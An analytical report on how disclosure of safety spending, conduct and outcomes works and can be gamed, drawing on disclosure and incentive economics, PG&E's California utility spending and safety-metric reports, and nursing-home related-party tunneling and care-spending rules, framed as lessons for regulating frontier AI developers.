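# Disclosing safety spending or safety conduct and results: what other industries show, and what it means for AI developers

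## What a disclosure rule can ask for and how its answers can mislead

Under mandatory disclosure, a government requires companies to publish facts about their products or operations and leaves readers to decide how to respond. A safety standard, by contrast, dictates what a company must do, and a tax changes what an action costs. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) trace the method in the United States to 1906, when Congress required accurate food labels, and to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which require companies selling stock to the public to reveal their earnings and liabilities. Since the mid-1980s, legislators have used disclosure widely against health and safety risks, expecting buyers, investors, workers and neighbours to put pressure on dangerous firms once they can identify them. The results have been mixed. In *Full Disclosure*,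 Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen such policies and concluded that the published information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its readers.

Lawmakers now face the same design problem with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. So far, these companies' legal duties concern practices and incidents. Some proposals would also require them to publish what they spend on safety or to spend a minimum amount on it.

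### Money, practices and results

A company spends money and uses other resources, such as staff and computing power, on safety practices. These include inspections, training, alarms, and giving someone the authority to stop the line. The practices change how often things go wrong and how badly. A disclosure rule can ask about the resources, the practices, or the results. For example, it could ask an imaginary paint factory that stores flammable solvent how much it spends on safety, how often it inspects its storage tanks, or how many fires it has had.

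- Spending disclosure is a duty to report the money or other resources that a firm devotes to safety or compliance. The factory reports that it spent $6 million on safety last year.
- Conduct disclosure is a duty to report what a firm does, including its procedures, tests, staffing and rule violations. The factory reports that its engineers tested 188 of its 200 pressure valves on schedule.
- Outcome disclosure is a duty to report what happened: injuries, releases, crashes, security breaches. The factory reports four solvent leaks and two injuries that kept workers at home.

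A reader can misjudge the factory even if all of these statements are true. The $6 million may have bought an alarm system that nobody maintains, the engineers may have hurried the valve tests, and the factory may have had only four leaks because it was lucky that year. A figure's usefulness depends on its informativeness, meaning how much it improves an outsider's estimate of how safe the firm is. An accurate figure can be almost uninformative. If every paint factory in the country reports that it tested all its valves, nobody can tell from the reports which one is most likely to burn.

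Gaming is improving the reported figure without improving safety. The paint factory has five main ways to do it:

- Relabelling moves existing costs or events into a more favourable category. The factory needed a new roof anyway, and its accountant books the job as fire protection.
- Inflating costs means paying more for the same protection. The factory buys its usual safety course from a sister company at twice the price, so safety spending rises and the workers learn nothing new.
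- Deferring work separates the money from the job. Managers report a budget for new valves and put off the installation until some later year.
- Underreporting leaves reportable events out of the count, by design or by neglect. A supervisor drives a worker with a burned hand to a private clinic and files no form.
- Redefining the event changes what counts. The factory starts to count only leaks above 50 litres, and the number of leaks halves overnight.

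Real companies have done similar things. Fung and colleagues describe manufacturers that cut their reported toxic pollution with "paper" changes to definitions or estimating techniques, and recall that Enron and WorldCom kept large expenses off their balance sheets to make their earnings look better. A firm can also improve its figures without reporting anything false. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives the example of hospitals that must publish some measures of patient safety but not others, and so may turn away high-risk patients or let unmeasured risks grow.

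### Two firms, two rankings

A small model shows when a figure ranks firms properly even if nobody games it. Suppose that

safety = spending × effectiveness

where safety is the number of accidents a firm prevents in a year, spending is in millions of dollars, and effectiveness is the number of accidents prevented per million. Two firms, Alder and Birch, run similar factories, and each would have ten accidents a year without any precautions. Alder spends $10 million with an effectiveness of 0.4 and prevents four accidents. Birch spends $6 million with an effectiveness of 1 and prevents six. Alder can therefore expect six accidents a year and Birch four, and an outsider who sees only the budgets will pick the wrong firm as the safer one.

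Alder spends 1.67 times as much as Birch, so ranking them by budget gives the right order only if Birch gets less than 1.67 times as much safety from each dollar. In the example Birch gets 2.5 times as much, so the budgets rank them wrongly. There are ordinary reasons to expect similarly wide gaps between real firms. An old plant may need expensive repairs to reach a level of safety that a new one has by design, and a company that has just had a disaster may spend heavily because it was unsafe.

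An accident count reflects how well a firm's safety measures work, but it also reflects luck. A firm that averages four accidents a year will have two in some years and seven in others. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) equals the square root of the expected number. As a share of the expected number *N*, the standard deviation is therefore 1/√*N*, which is 10% for 100 accidents, 20% for 25, 50% for four and 100% for one. A firm that averages one accident a year will report none in about 37% of years.

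Official statisticians treat deaths in the same way. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, explains that the US National Center for Health Statistics regards even a complete count of deaths as one of many results that the same circumstances could have produced. For data through 2022, the centre printed an asterisk in place of most death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths, which have a relative error of 23% or more. A rate based on 50 deaths is still quite uncertain. In one of the paper's worked examples, such a rate is 39.5 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.3 to 52.1. Dividing by population, or by hours worked in a factory, makes large and small places comparable but does not change the relative error.

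The chance that a single year's count shows whether Alder or Birch is safer depends on what kind of event the firms count. In each row of the table, Alder's expected number of events is one and a half times Birch's.

| Expected events per year (Alder / Birch) | Birch reports fewer | Equal counts | Alder reports fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 / 100 (minor injuries) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 6 / 4 (serious accidents) | 68.2% | 10.6% | 21.2% |
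| 0.06 / 0.04 (explosions) | 5.6% | 90.7% | 3.7% |

One year of minor injury counts is enough for an outsider to distinguish the expected difference between firms from chance at the usual 95% standard. Serious accidents would take about ten years of counts, and explosions more than 900. Counts of frequent events therefore rank firms well on those events, but whether minor injuries help predict explosions is a separate question.

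### Monitoring inputs or outputs

Economists treat the choice of what to disclose as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about how. Spending is an input and safety is an output. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is the gap between what improves the measure and what serves the principal's goal, and risk is the noise that the agent cannot control. Spending figures carry little risk, because a firm sets its own budget, but they may carry a great deal of distortion. A count of serious accidents carries little distortion but a lot of risk, at least while the firm reports honestly.

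A distorted performance measure weakens incentives even where noise does not matter. Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that a contract rewarding something other than the principal's real objective will generally provide less than the best possible incentives, even for an agent who is indifferent to risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. By the same reasoning, rewarding safety spending would draw managers towards precautions that cost money and show up in the accounts. A slower production schedule may prevent more accidents than a new sprinkler system, but it appears in the accounts as lost revenue.

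The case for monitoring outputs also depends on who bears the consequences. In *Input Versus Output Monitoring*, Khalil and Lawarree (1995) found that the better choice depends mainly on who is the residual claimant, the party that keeps whatever remains after the others have received their agreed payments. The principal does better to monitor the input if it keeps the remainder, and the output if the agent does. A principal who can choose both who keeps the remainder and what to monitor will keep the remainder and monitor the input.

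People who live beside a paint factory are not party to such a contract, but they bear losses that the factory never pays for, which puts them closer to the principal who keeps the remainder. By that rough analogy, they should want to know about inputs. The input they care about is how careful managers and workers are, and a budget line records only the part of that care that shows up as spending.

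Limits on what a firm can pay are another reason to look beyond results. Hueth and Melkonyan (2003), in *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation*, model a regulator who can penalise pollution, monitor the firm's actions, or prescribe a technology. If the penalty could be as large as the harm, and pollution were cheap to measure, the regulator would do best to penalise results and leave the method to the firm, which knows its own plant better. The case for penalising results weakens when the harm exceeds the firm's wealth. Suppose a factory is worth $100 million and an explosion would cost the town $500 million. A precaution that costs $1 million and lowers the probability of an explosion by half a percentage point saves the town $2.5 million on average. It saves the owners at most $500,000, so they have no financial reason to take it. Monitoring the precaution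 may then be worth the expense. The paper is about penalties, not publication, but bad publicity affects a firm's owners in much the same way, through lost sales and a lower share price, and they cannot lose more than the firm is worth.

*Catching the agent on the wrong foot* (Khalil and Lawarrée, 2001) shows that a principal with several possible measures gains by choosing afterwards which to check, because an agent who wants to misrepresent itself may find it too costly to fake them all. Disclosure laws, by contrast, usually fix the figure in advance, so every firm knows which number to improve.

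### What readers can use

A disclosed figure improves safety only through a series of steps, which Fung and colleagues call the action cycle. A rule produces new information, readers notice it and weigh it, they act differently, and the firm notices the change and responds. The cycle can break at any step. Fung and colleagues found that readers use a figure when it has value for their own goals, fits the way they already make decisions, and is easy for them to understand. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) say the most important condition for success is that the information becomes part of routine decisions by both readers and disclosing firms.

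Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County met these conditions. Since 1997 restaurants there have had to display a letter grade from A to C, based on an inspector's score on a 100-point checklist, with deductions for faults such as rodent droppings and lapses in hand washing. Diners see the grade at the door, when they are deciding where to eat. According to early research that Fung and colleagues cite, revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. In the terms used above, this is conduct disclosure, and it helps that an inspector produces the grade and the restaurant only displays it.

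Hospitals are a contrary case. The US Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others, and it urged public disclosure of serious errors. By 2004 Fung and colleagues judged the states' disclosure systems ineffective. Errors are hard to measure, even though an outcome measure seems the natural choice for hospitals. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome can take a long investigation and expert judgement. Few people are in the room when a mistake happens, and sometimes none of them realises it. Patients also continued to choose hospitals on the advice of doctors and family. Weil and colleagues conclude more generally that policymakers should look for tools other than disclosure where there is no consensus on how to measure a risk.

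### The case for spending figures

Spending figures do well on several of these tests, which helps explain their appeal to legislators. Dollars are easy to understand, and investors already read company accounts. More importantly, a budget exists before anyone gets hurt, while outcome figures stay at zero until there is an injury or at least a leak. An explosion like the one at Alder can be expected about once in 17 years, so the count will probably stay at zero through several parliaments. A legislator who wants some evidence of care before then has to ask about spending or conduct.

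Spending figures also come from an accounting system that already exists. Listed companies hire independent auditors, and in the United States the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces detailed rules on what the accounts must contain. Measures designed specifically for safety can cost far more to collect. Stanford RegLab, a research group on regulation, reports that American medical practices spend an average of 785 hours per physician each year on reporting quality measures. It puts the average cost of one disclosure about internal financial controls at $2.2 million for a listed company. Disclosure rules can also take up regulators' time. When New York graded its restaurants, inspectors handled disputes over grades in time they would otherwise have spent on the worst offenders.

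Alder and Birch's model supports disclosing spending for some narrower purposes. Effectiveness multiplies spending, so a firm that spends almost nothing is unlikely to prevent much, however able its engineers are. A very low figure is therefore more informative than a high one. If a firm's effectiveness changes slowly, a sudden cut in its safety budget is a warning, even when comparing its spending with another firm's would be worthless. To compare firms of different sizes, an outsider can use the safety share, which is safety spending, staff or computing power divided by the firm's total, but this share can fall simply because the rest of the firm grew.

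Audited accounts provide less assurance about safety spending than they appear to, because "safety" is not a standard line in them. An auditor can confirm that the paint factory paid for a roof, but whether the roof counts as safety spending depends on a definition. If legislators have not written one, the factory's managers will. Financial reports took decades to become as comparable as they are now. Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, an earlier paper with the same main title, report that Congress gave the SEC authority over accounting standards in 1934, that companies did not have to reveal which accounting policies they used until 1963, and that an authoritative mechanism for uniform standards took about 40 years to arrive. Crises and organised investors drove most of the progress. A new safety figure would start without established standards, and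 quite possibly without organised investors pressing for them.

Industries with long experience of disclosure offer evidence on how much these weaknesses matter in practice. For each industry, we can ask what outsiders learned from the disclosed figure, how firms distorted it, and who found out. Whether anyone found out often depended on outside measurement, meaning a figure from a source other than the reporting firm, such as an inspector, a sensor, a payroll system or a hospital bill, because without one an honest report can look the same as a skillfully manipulated one.

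## A California utility that reports both safety spending and safety results

On 9 September 2010, a gas transmission pipeline exploded beneath San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, traced the rupture to a defective weld in pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The company's records wrongly described that stretch of pipe as seamless.

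The disaster also raised the question of whether PG&E had underspent on safety. Its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), hired Overland Consulting to audit the company's gas transmission spending. Overland concluded that PG&E had spent less than its rates provided for, and that the gas transmission business had collected about $430 million more than it needed to earn its authorized profit. PG&E hired the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, which reviewed the spending records and concluded that the company had not underspent.

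The two firms could disagree even if both read the accounts correctly, because the authorized amount was itself an estimate. For most of the period, negotiated settlements set PG&E's gas transmission rates. A settlement can set what customers pay without setting a budget for each task, so an expert comparing actual with authorized spending first has to estimate the authorized amount.

Suppose a company asks for $200 million, including $50 million for pipe inspections, and settles for $180 million. Inspections get $45 million if every task is cut by the same percentage, or $30 million if the whole cut comes from inspections. If the company then spends $40 million on inspections, it has underspent by $5 million or overspent by $10 million, depending on which assumption the expert makes.

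A revenue surplus is also different from a spending cut. A company can spend its full budget and still earn more than its authorized profit because it sold more than expected. Neither comparison shows whether the authorized amount was enough to keep the pipeline safe. PG&E could have spent its full budget and still overlooked a bad weld in a pipe it had recorded as seamless.

A state Senate committee nevertheless wrote in a 2017 analysis that utilities had at times left authorized safety money unspent or used it for other purposes, and that this may have contributed to deaths and damage, most notably at San Bruno. The Public Advocates Office (2025), which represents utility customers before the CPUC, quotes the analysis.

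### How the spending reports work

PG&E has filed yearly spending reports since 2011, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC later tightened the rules and applied them to the state's other energy utilities. The reports are now called Risk Spending Accountability Reports.

The process starts with a general rate case, a proceeding held every few years in which PG&E asks for money, other parties challenge the request, and the CPUC decides how much customers will pay. PG&E may then move money between programs, provided that it can justify the change. Each year it lists its programs for safety, reliability and maintenance, and gives an "imputed adopted cost" for each. This is the amount that the rate case allowed for the program, or an estimate of it if the decision did not go into that much detail. Beside it, PG&E puts what it actually spent and, where possible,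 the number of work units, such as miles of wire replaced. It must explain any of these differences:

- Operating expenses differ from the authorized amount by more than $10 million, or by more than $5 million and 20%.
- Capital spending differs by more than $20 million, or by more than $10 million and 20%.
- The number of work units differs by more than 20%.

Expenses and capital spending affect the company's profits differently. A utility recovers its authorized expenses from customers in the same year and earns no return on them, so any of that money it doesn't spend adds to its profit. It recovers capital spending over many years and earns a return on it, so spending more on capital can raise its profit in the long run.

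CPUC's *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016), the first staff report of its kind, compared two years of spending with the amounts authorized in the 2014 rate case. PG&E spent $7.99 billion of the $8.06 billion authorized for safety-related work, a shortfall of 1%. It spent 8% less than authorized in 2014 and 7% more in 2015. Excluding the part of the excess that PG&E could later recover from customers, the shortfall was 3%.

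Individual programs were much further from their budgets. PG&E spent 52% less than authorized on replacing distribution transformers in 2014 and 26% less in 2015. The CPUC had identified mapping the gas distribution network as a safety priority and approved nearly all the money PG&E requested for it. PG&E spent 43% of the approved amount in 2014 and 44% in 2015. The 2014 underspending came four years after a pipe with faulty records exploded, although that pipe belonged to the transmission network.

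A shortfall could also have a reasonable explanation. PG&E spent about $143 million less than authorized on its gas pipeline replacement program over the two years. It told the CPUC that it had decided to replace leaking service lines, the small pipes that run to individual buildings, instead of repairing them. It recorded that work in another category, which went about $90 million over budget. The staff could therefore see where much of the money had gone, but they could not tell from the accounts which pipes were more dangerous.

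### What goes into the total

In CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025), a letter sent to the company that December, staff found that PG&E had spent $15.8 billion in 2024, 15.4% more than the authorized $13.7 billion. But nearly half of the $2.1 billion difference came from two categories. Connecting customers to the electricity network accounted for $501 million, and company-wide costs, which include employee health, retirement and incentive pay, accounted for $463 million.

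PG&E also has to publish a narrower total, for spending on safety-related risk mitigation, in a yearly report on its safety results. But PG&E's *2024 Safety Performance Metrics Report* (2025) lists $5,270,932,900 in safety-related capital spending on electricity distribution, the same figure that CPUC gives for all capital spending on electricity distribution, including $1.18 billion for customer connections.

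PG&E's *2025 Safety Performance Metrics Report* (2026) puts the company's safety-related capital spending for 2025 at $8.86 billion, 52% more than authorized. One line in that total, which includes the final cost of buying PG&E's new general office in Oakland, came to $1.53 billion against an authorized $355 million. Without that line, the overspend is 34%. PG&E discloses the purchase in a footnote, so a careful reader can find it, but someone who compared only the percentages for 2025 and the year before would mistake the cost of an office building for extra safety work.

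Changes in bookkeeping can also make spending look lower than it is. In 2024 PG&E recorded $41 million for emergency preparedness on its electricity network, 79% less than authorized. Much of the gap arose because PG&E, after filing its rate case, created a new account for wildfire work and moved costs such as weather stations and wildfire cameras into it. PG&E said it wanted to identify wildfire spending more clearly. Staff asked for a table matching the old accounts to the new ones, and told PG&E to include an updated version in each later report.

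An authorized budget is not always a good standard either. The CPUC refused to continue funding a program to protect gas pipelines from excess pressure because it was not convinced the benefits justified the cost. PG&E considered excess pressure one of its highest safety risks and spent $22 million on the program anyway. It took the money from elsewhere in the company and, when staff asked, did not say how much came from each source.

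### More money for less work

One of PG&E's largest overspends in 2024 was on replacing worn overhead equipment, such as crossarms, leaking transformers and wires, before it failed. PG&E spent $252.2 million, compared with an authorized $144.9 million. Replacements cost an average of $14,149 each, compared with $7,415 in the budget.

CPUC does not give the number of replacements, but dividing the spending by the unit cost gives an estimate. By this estimate, the budget would have paid for about 19,500 replacements, and PG&E completed about 17,800, or about 9% fewer. It spent 74% more than budgeted.

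The calculation assumes that the unit costs cover the whole program. We can test the method on a smaller program, the recoating of corroded gas pipes, for which the CPUC gives both costs and counts. Multiplying the authorized unit cost by the five planned jobs gives almost exactly the authorized budget. Multiplying the actual unit cost by the 23 completed jobs gives $9.1 million, slightly less than the $9.5 million PG&E spent. If the overhead program also had some costs outside its units, PG&E would have replaced even less equipment than we estimated.

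| Program in 2024 | Authorized | Spent | Unit cost, authorized / actual | Units, authorized / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead equipment replacement | $144.9 million | $252.2 million | $7,415 / $14,149 | 19,500 / 17,800 (estimate) |
| Overhead repairs | $22.1 million | $139.9 million | $917 / $2,410 | 24,100 / 58,000 (estimate) |
| Recoating of corroded gas pipes | $0.3 million | $9.5 million | $63,187 / $397,522 | 5 / 23 (count) |

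PG&E overspent on all three programs, but it did more work than planned in only two of them. The company was trying to reduce a backlog of overhead repairs in areas with a high fire risk, and it probably completed more than twice as many repairs as the budget assumed. An outsider who saw only the spending could not have told that one program completed extra repairs while another made fewer replacements than planned.

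The higher unit cost does not prove waste, because the CPUC had based its $7,415 figure on costs from 2016 to 2018, while PG&E had forecast $12,677 from more recent data. PG&E blamed the difference on rising labour costs and said the scope of the program had not changed. At the price PG&E paid, the full authorized workload would have cost about $276 million, so the budget was too low for the work, whether or not PG&E could have done it more cheaply.

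The reporting rules would not necessarily have exposed the shortfall in work. PG&E had to explain the overspend because it exceeded $20 million, but the 9% drop in units was well below the 20% threshold for requiring an explanation. The company also has to state whether it is completing each program, but it did so only for programs that had underspent by enough to require an explanation. This left out any program that had overspent and done too little work. Staff told PG&E that the rule applies to every program.

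Even a count of completed work can depend on accounting, as the gas pipe example shows. Twelve of the 23 jobs appeared in the program because PG&E had lowered the minimum length of pipe for which it treats recoating as capital spending from 100 feet to 40. Workers would have done the same recoating under either rule. The CPUC did not accuse PG&E of changing the threshold to improve its figures, but the change let the company earn a return on work it would previously have treated as an expense.

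### Planned replacement and emergencies

PG&E's largest problem in the 2024 review was in a much smaller program, which replaces deteriorated overhead conductors (the wires that carry electricity between poles) outside the state's high fire-threat districts. PG&E spent $4.9 million of the $46.9 million authorized for this work in 2024. By the Public Advocates Office's count, this was the fifth year in a row that PG&E had underspent and left planned replacements unfinished. The shortfalls totaled $101 million.

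Over the same five years, PG&E overspent on emergency replacements, including those of wires that had already failed. In 2024 it spent $480 million on them, $220 million more than authorized. Together, the two programs were $178 million, or 58%, over budget. A reader who saw only the total might have concluded that PG&E was taking unusual care of its network.

The Public Advocates Office argued that neglecting planned work had caused some of the emergencies. It pointed out that, excluding days of severe storms, wires fell 3,199 times in 2024, compared with 2,673 in 2012, and that the yearly number had been above the 2012 level for four years running. A fallen wire can electrocute someone or start a fire. An independent safety monitor had also calculated that PG&E would need to replace about 800 miles of conductor a year to meet its own target of a 100-year service life. The company was replacing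 an average of 442 miles a year across all its programs.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence connecting the two budgets is incomplete. PG&E told the office that failing conductors had contributed to its emergency spending, but it meant secondary conductors, the low-voltage wires that run to customers. The neglected program replaces primary conductors, which carry higher voltages. PG&E also said that more thorough inspections had led it to classify more conductors as urgent, so some of the emergency spending may reflect better detection of old faults.

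PG&E's explanation for the underspending changed when staff asked about it. It first said it had prioritized strengthening its lines against wildfire. It later said the main reason was that it had moved money to emergency replacements, extra network capacity and new poles. PG&E did not say how much had gone to each, and CPUC concluded that it was impossible to verify whether the decision had been prudent without those amounts.

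Staff also asked when PG&E expected to finish the postponed work. The company declined to answer, citing a 2022 decision in which the CPUC had rejected a proposal to make utilities file action plans for unfinished work. Staff replied that they had asked only for an estimated date. A year earlier, the Public Advocates Office (Cal Advocates) had already reported unfinished work in 16 electricity distribution programs and a halt to the replacement of old gas pipes. Yearly disclosure made the delays visible but did not require PG&E to catch up.

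### Falsified jobs and missing leaks

If spending is such a poor guide, it is tempting to rely on results. PG&E's history shows that employees can game those too.

Before digging near underground pipes and cables, a contractor calls 811, a service that passes the request on to the utilities in the area. PG&E must then find its lines and mark them on the ground, normally within two working days. A contractor who starts digging before the lines are marked may hit a gas pipe. From 2012 to 2017, PG&E employees falsified records of these "locate and mark" jobs, making tens of thousands of late jobs look on time. According to the CPUC's safety staff, the company had too few people to do the work and pressured them to avoid late jobs.

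The CPUC's safety staff uncovered the falsification through an investigation. The published figures had shown no sign of it. The CPUC opened a formal case in December 2018, which ended in 2020 with $110 million in fines and safety improvements paid for by PG&E's shareholders.

This kind of figure is easy to falsify because only part of it comes from outside the company. The 811 service keeps its own count of requests, but PG&E's employees recorded when they had responded. An outsider could have checked the number of requests but not how many responses were late. Counting damaged pipes would not have solved the problem, because that number depends heavily on things other than punctual marking. PG&E found that 48% of the cases in which an outside digger was at fault had involved no request to 811.

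PG&E used to pay a bonus for low leak counts, as the San Francisco Chronicle reported after the San Bruno explosion, and the number of reported leaks rose once the bonus ended. Crews had probably been missing leaks or leaving them out, though better surveys may also have contributed to the increase. The bonus rewarded people who could lower the count by looking less carefully. Care providers have a similar conflict of interest when they report harm to their own patients.

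A leak is a precursor event, a small failure that can signal a coming disaster. Underreporting leaks makes the statistics misleading and also deprives the company of information it needs to choose which pipes to repair.

### What the safety metrics caught

PG&E's yearly Safety Performance Metrics Report now covers 32 measures, including fires, injuries, fallen wires and response times. For each measure, the company must describe its controls against biased reporting and say whether the measure affects executives' pay. In 2025, bonuses depended partly on the number of fires started by PG&E's electrical equipment, adjusted for weather. The number of fallen wires did not affect executives' bonuses or performance goals, so executives had less incentive to undercount fallen wires but also less incentive to prevent them.

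Definitions still make a large difference. PG&E files a separate set of 32 measures, which the CPUC introduced after the company went through bankruptcy. The two reports for 2025, filed on the same day, give different rates of serious injury and death among employees. The Safety Performance Metrics Report gives a rate of 0.003 per 200,000 hours worked, which implies about one serious injury. PG&E's *Safety and Operational Metrics Report* (2026) gives 0.04, which represents 12. The higher rate includes every work injury on a list of serious types, such as broken bones that need surgery. The lower one uses an industry method that puts more weight on the amount of energy involved in an accident. Both definitions may be useful, but readers need both reports to know how much the choice matters.

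An outside audit, which the CPUC ordered and made PG&E's shareholders pay for, also found errors in the second set of measures. PG&E lists "significant" accuracy findings for eight measures, covering outages, fallen wires, inspections and repairs. Some events had inconsistent labels for whether they happened in a high fire-threat district. Employees also made mistakes when calculating inspection deadlines by hand, which affected the reported share of missed inspections. PG&E has corrected the figures for 2024 and 2025 and plans to correct those for 2022 and 2023, but it does not intend to correct those for 2021.

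PG&E reports that it met all 32 of its targets in 2025, but it proposes those targets itself and aims to set them at levels that would indicate poor performance or insufficient progress. For example, it took an average of 29 minutes to respond to electrical emergencies, against a target of 44. It completed 77.7% of the required repairs in high fire-threat districts and then lowered its target for the next year from 73.8% to 65.4%. Targets this loose can alert the regulator to a collapse in performance but not to a gradual decline.

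These targets also could not have revealed the neglected conductors, because the ones for fallen wires all apply to high fire-threat districts, and the replacement program covers the rest of the network. The company-wide count of fallen wires in the Safety Performance Metrics Report, which has no such target, did draw attention to the problem. But the increase became evidence of neglect only when the Public Advocates Office compared it with the budget for a single program and the miles of wire that PG&E had failed to replace.

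In 2025 the company-wide count, again excluding severe storm days, fell by 19% to 2,582, slightly below its level in 2012. Fires started by PG&E's equipment fell from 532 to 412. The square-root rule for random variation would make chance an unlikely explanation for drops this large, but the rule assumes that events are independent, and one windy day can bring down many wires at once. Telling how much of the improvement will last would take several more years of counts or a good adjustment for weather.

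## Nursing homes: cost reports, payroll records and reported falls

The United States has about 15,000 nursing homes that do much the same work and fill in the same forms, so outsiders can compare them with one another. That is harder with PG&E, which has few close equivalents. Most of the homes' money comes from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, and Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees both, requires homes to report their costs, staffing and residents' injuries. State inspectors also visit about once a year. CMS publishes many of the results on a website called Care Compare, where it rates each home from one to five stars.

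Families need help choosing a nursing home because they can rarely judge its care before a relative moves in, and moving a frail person out again is risky.

### Profits hidden in the rent

Nursing homes look barely profitable in their federal cost reports. In *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care* (2024, revised September 2025), Gandhi and Olenski put the average reported profit margin over two decades at 0.13%. In 2019, 46.6% of homes reported a loss. Yet only about 1% of homes close each year, and buyers pay around $100,000 per bed for homes that report average earnings of about $1,300 per bed.

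Payments between companies with the same owner can explain the puzzle. Suppose a nursing home owns a building that costs it $600,000 a year in interest, depreciation and tax. Its owner sets up a second company, sells it the building, and has the home rent the building back for $1 million a year. The home now reports $400,000 more in costs and that much less in profit, but the owner has lost nothing, because the second company collects the difference. Economists call this tunneling, and the paint factory's overpriced safety course is another example of it.

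In 2021, 77% of American nursing homes did business with at least one related party, the accounting term for a company with the same owner. These arrangements are usually legal and benefit owners in several ways. Many states base Medicaid payments partly on reported costs, so reporting higher costs can raise those payments. A home that looks poor also has a better argument against expensive regulation, and a resident's family has less to win in a malpractice suit.

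The federal reports are too unreliable to show how much money moves this way. Nobody audits them, and one home with 25 beds reported an annual profit of more than $6 billion. Gandhi and Olenski therefore used reports from Illinois, which has required details of related-party payments since 2000. Illinois also uses the reports to set Medicaid payments, so homes have some reason to fear an audit. Related-party payments in Illinois rose from $366 million in 2001 to $807 million in 2021. Rent and management fees made up 77% of them, although these are small items in a typical home's budget. An auditor can't easily tell how much management a home has received, or what it should have cost.

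To find the markup, Gandhi and Olenski write a home's true cost for a service as

true cost = direct spending + θ × related-party payments

where direct spending goes to outsiders, such as a bank or an employee, and θ (theta) is the share of the related-party payments that covers real costs. If θ is 1, there is no markup. Nobody outside the companies can observe θ, but it affects what happens when a home switches to a related party. If the real cost of the service stays the same, an honest switch leaves the home's total reported cost unchanged, and any jump in the total is markup.

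The study found 83 homes that went from owning their buildings to renting them from a related party, and 79 that began paying a related management company. It followed each home from four years before the switch to four years after. It compared them with homes that had not switched, to remove the effect of general changes in costs.

Homes that began renting their buildings from related parties paid those parties $4,328 more per bed each year and saved $2,561 on the direct costs of ownership. Their total property costs rose by about $1,750 per bed, or 42%, although the building and ultimate owner stayed the same. That increase is about 40% of the new payments, which suggests that this share of the rent was markup. Gandhi and Olenski estimate 36% after allowing for how much each home paid. Management costs rose by about 25% after homes switched to related-party managers, and the estimated markup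 was 42% of the fees.

The study found no meaningful change in beds, occupancy, nursing hours or residents' health, which makes it less likely that better buildings or better managers justified the higher costs. The health estimates are imprecise, so they do not rule out a modest effect. The timing is stronger evidence, because property costs jumped in the year of the switch and had shown no unusual trend before it.

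Gandhi and Olenski then applied the markups to every home in Illinois that paid related parties. In 2019 the average home reported a profit of $137,632 and, by their estimate, hid another $290,766. Hidden profits were therefore 68% of the total, up from 57% in 2000.

The 68% estimate is less certain than the finding that the markups exist. The 95% confidence interval for the markup's share of payments is 16% to 56% for rent and 12% to 72% for management fees. About 62% of Illinois homes already used related parties in 2000, so the data do not show their switch, and the estimate assumes that their markups were similar to those of homes that switched later. The hidden amounts also varied widely around the average. A third of the yearly reports showed no related-party payments, while in the top 5% of the reports that did, the hidden amount was about $1.3 million or more.

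A spokesperson for the American Health Care Association, the main trade group for nursing homes, told KFF Health News for *Nursing Home Owners Drained Cash During Pandemic While Residents Deteriorated* that there is no evidence that related companies charge more than independent contractors for the same services. The Illinois study does not test this claim directly, because it mainly compares homes with their own past. KFF Health News came closer by comparing for-profit homes in New York in 2020. Those with a related landlord spent a 19% larger share of their revenue on rent than those with an unrelated one, though some of that gap may reflect differences in location or buildings.

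Regulators have relied on the reported figures for important decisions. When CMS set a national minimum for nurse staffing, the trade group sued and cited a study in which nearly 60% of homes had negative operating margins. In Illinois, 55% of homes already met the proposed standard for registered nurses. Gandhi and Olenski calculate that 79% would have met it if homes had spent their hidden profits on these nurses. They offer this as an illustration of scale and don't consider whether enough nurses were available. The federal health department repealed the minimum in December 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *Emerging Legal Issues for Skilled Nursing Facilities in New York*, the department cited the burden on rural and underserved areas that were already short of workers.

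### Rules on the share spent on care

Some states go beyond publishing costs and require homes to spend a minimum share of revenue on care, much as federal law does for health insurers. In New York, the minimum has been 70% since January 2022, and 40% of revenue must go to staff who work directly with residents. A home that falls short must pay the state the difference, according to *New York’s Direct Care Minimum Spending Ratio* (2022), an analysis by the Long Term Care Community Coalition, which campaigns for residents. The coalition adds that Massachusetts and New Jersey passed similar laws in 2020.

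New York's draft rules address the simplest kind of relabelling, in which a home counts other costs as care. *DOH Releases Draft Regulations on Nursing Home Minimum Direct Care Spending*, a summary by the trade association LeadingAge New York, lists costs that do not count, including rent, debt payments and most administration. A home therefore cannot reach the 70% minimum for direct care spending by paying inflated rent.

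Owners can still use inflated rent to avoid another part of the law, which requires homes to pay the state any surplus above 5% of their expenses. Suppose a home with $20 million in revenue spends $14 million on care and $4 million on everything else. It meets the 70% minimum exactly and has a surplus of $2 million. Its expenses are $18 million, so it may keep $900,000 and owes the state $1.1 million. If its owner raises the rent by $1.1 million, the surplus falls to $900,000 and the home owes nothing. Unless the state rejects the new rent, the owner keeps the $1.1 million as rent, and the share spent on care is still 70%.

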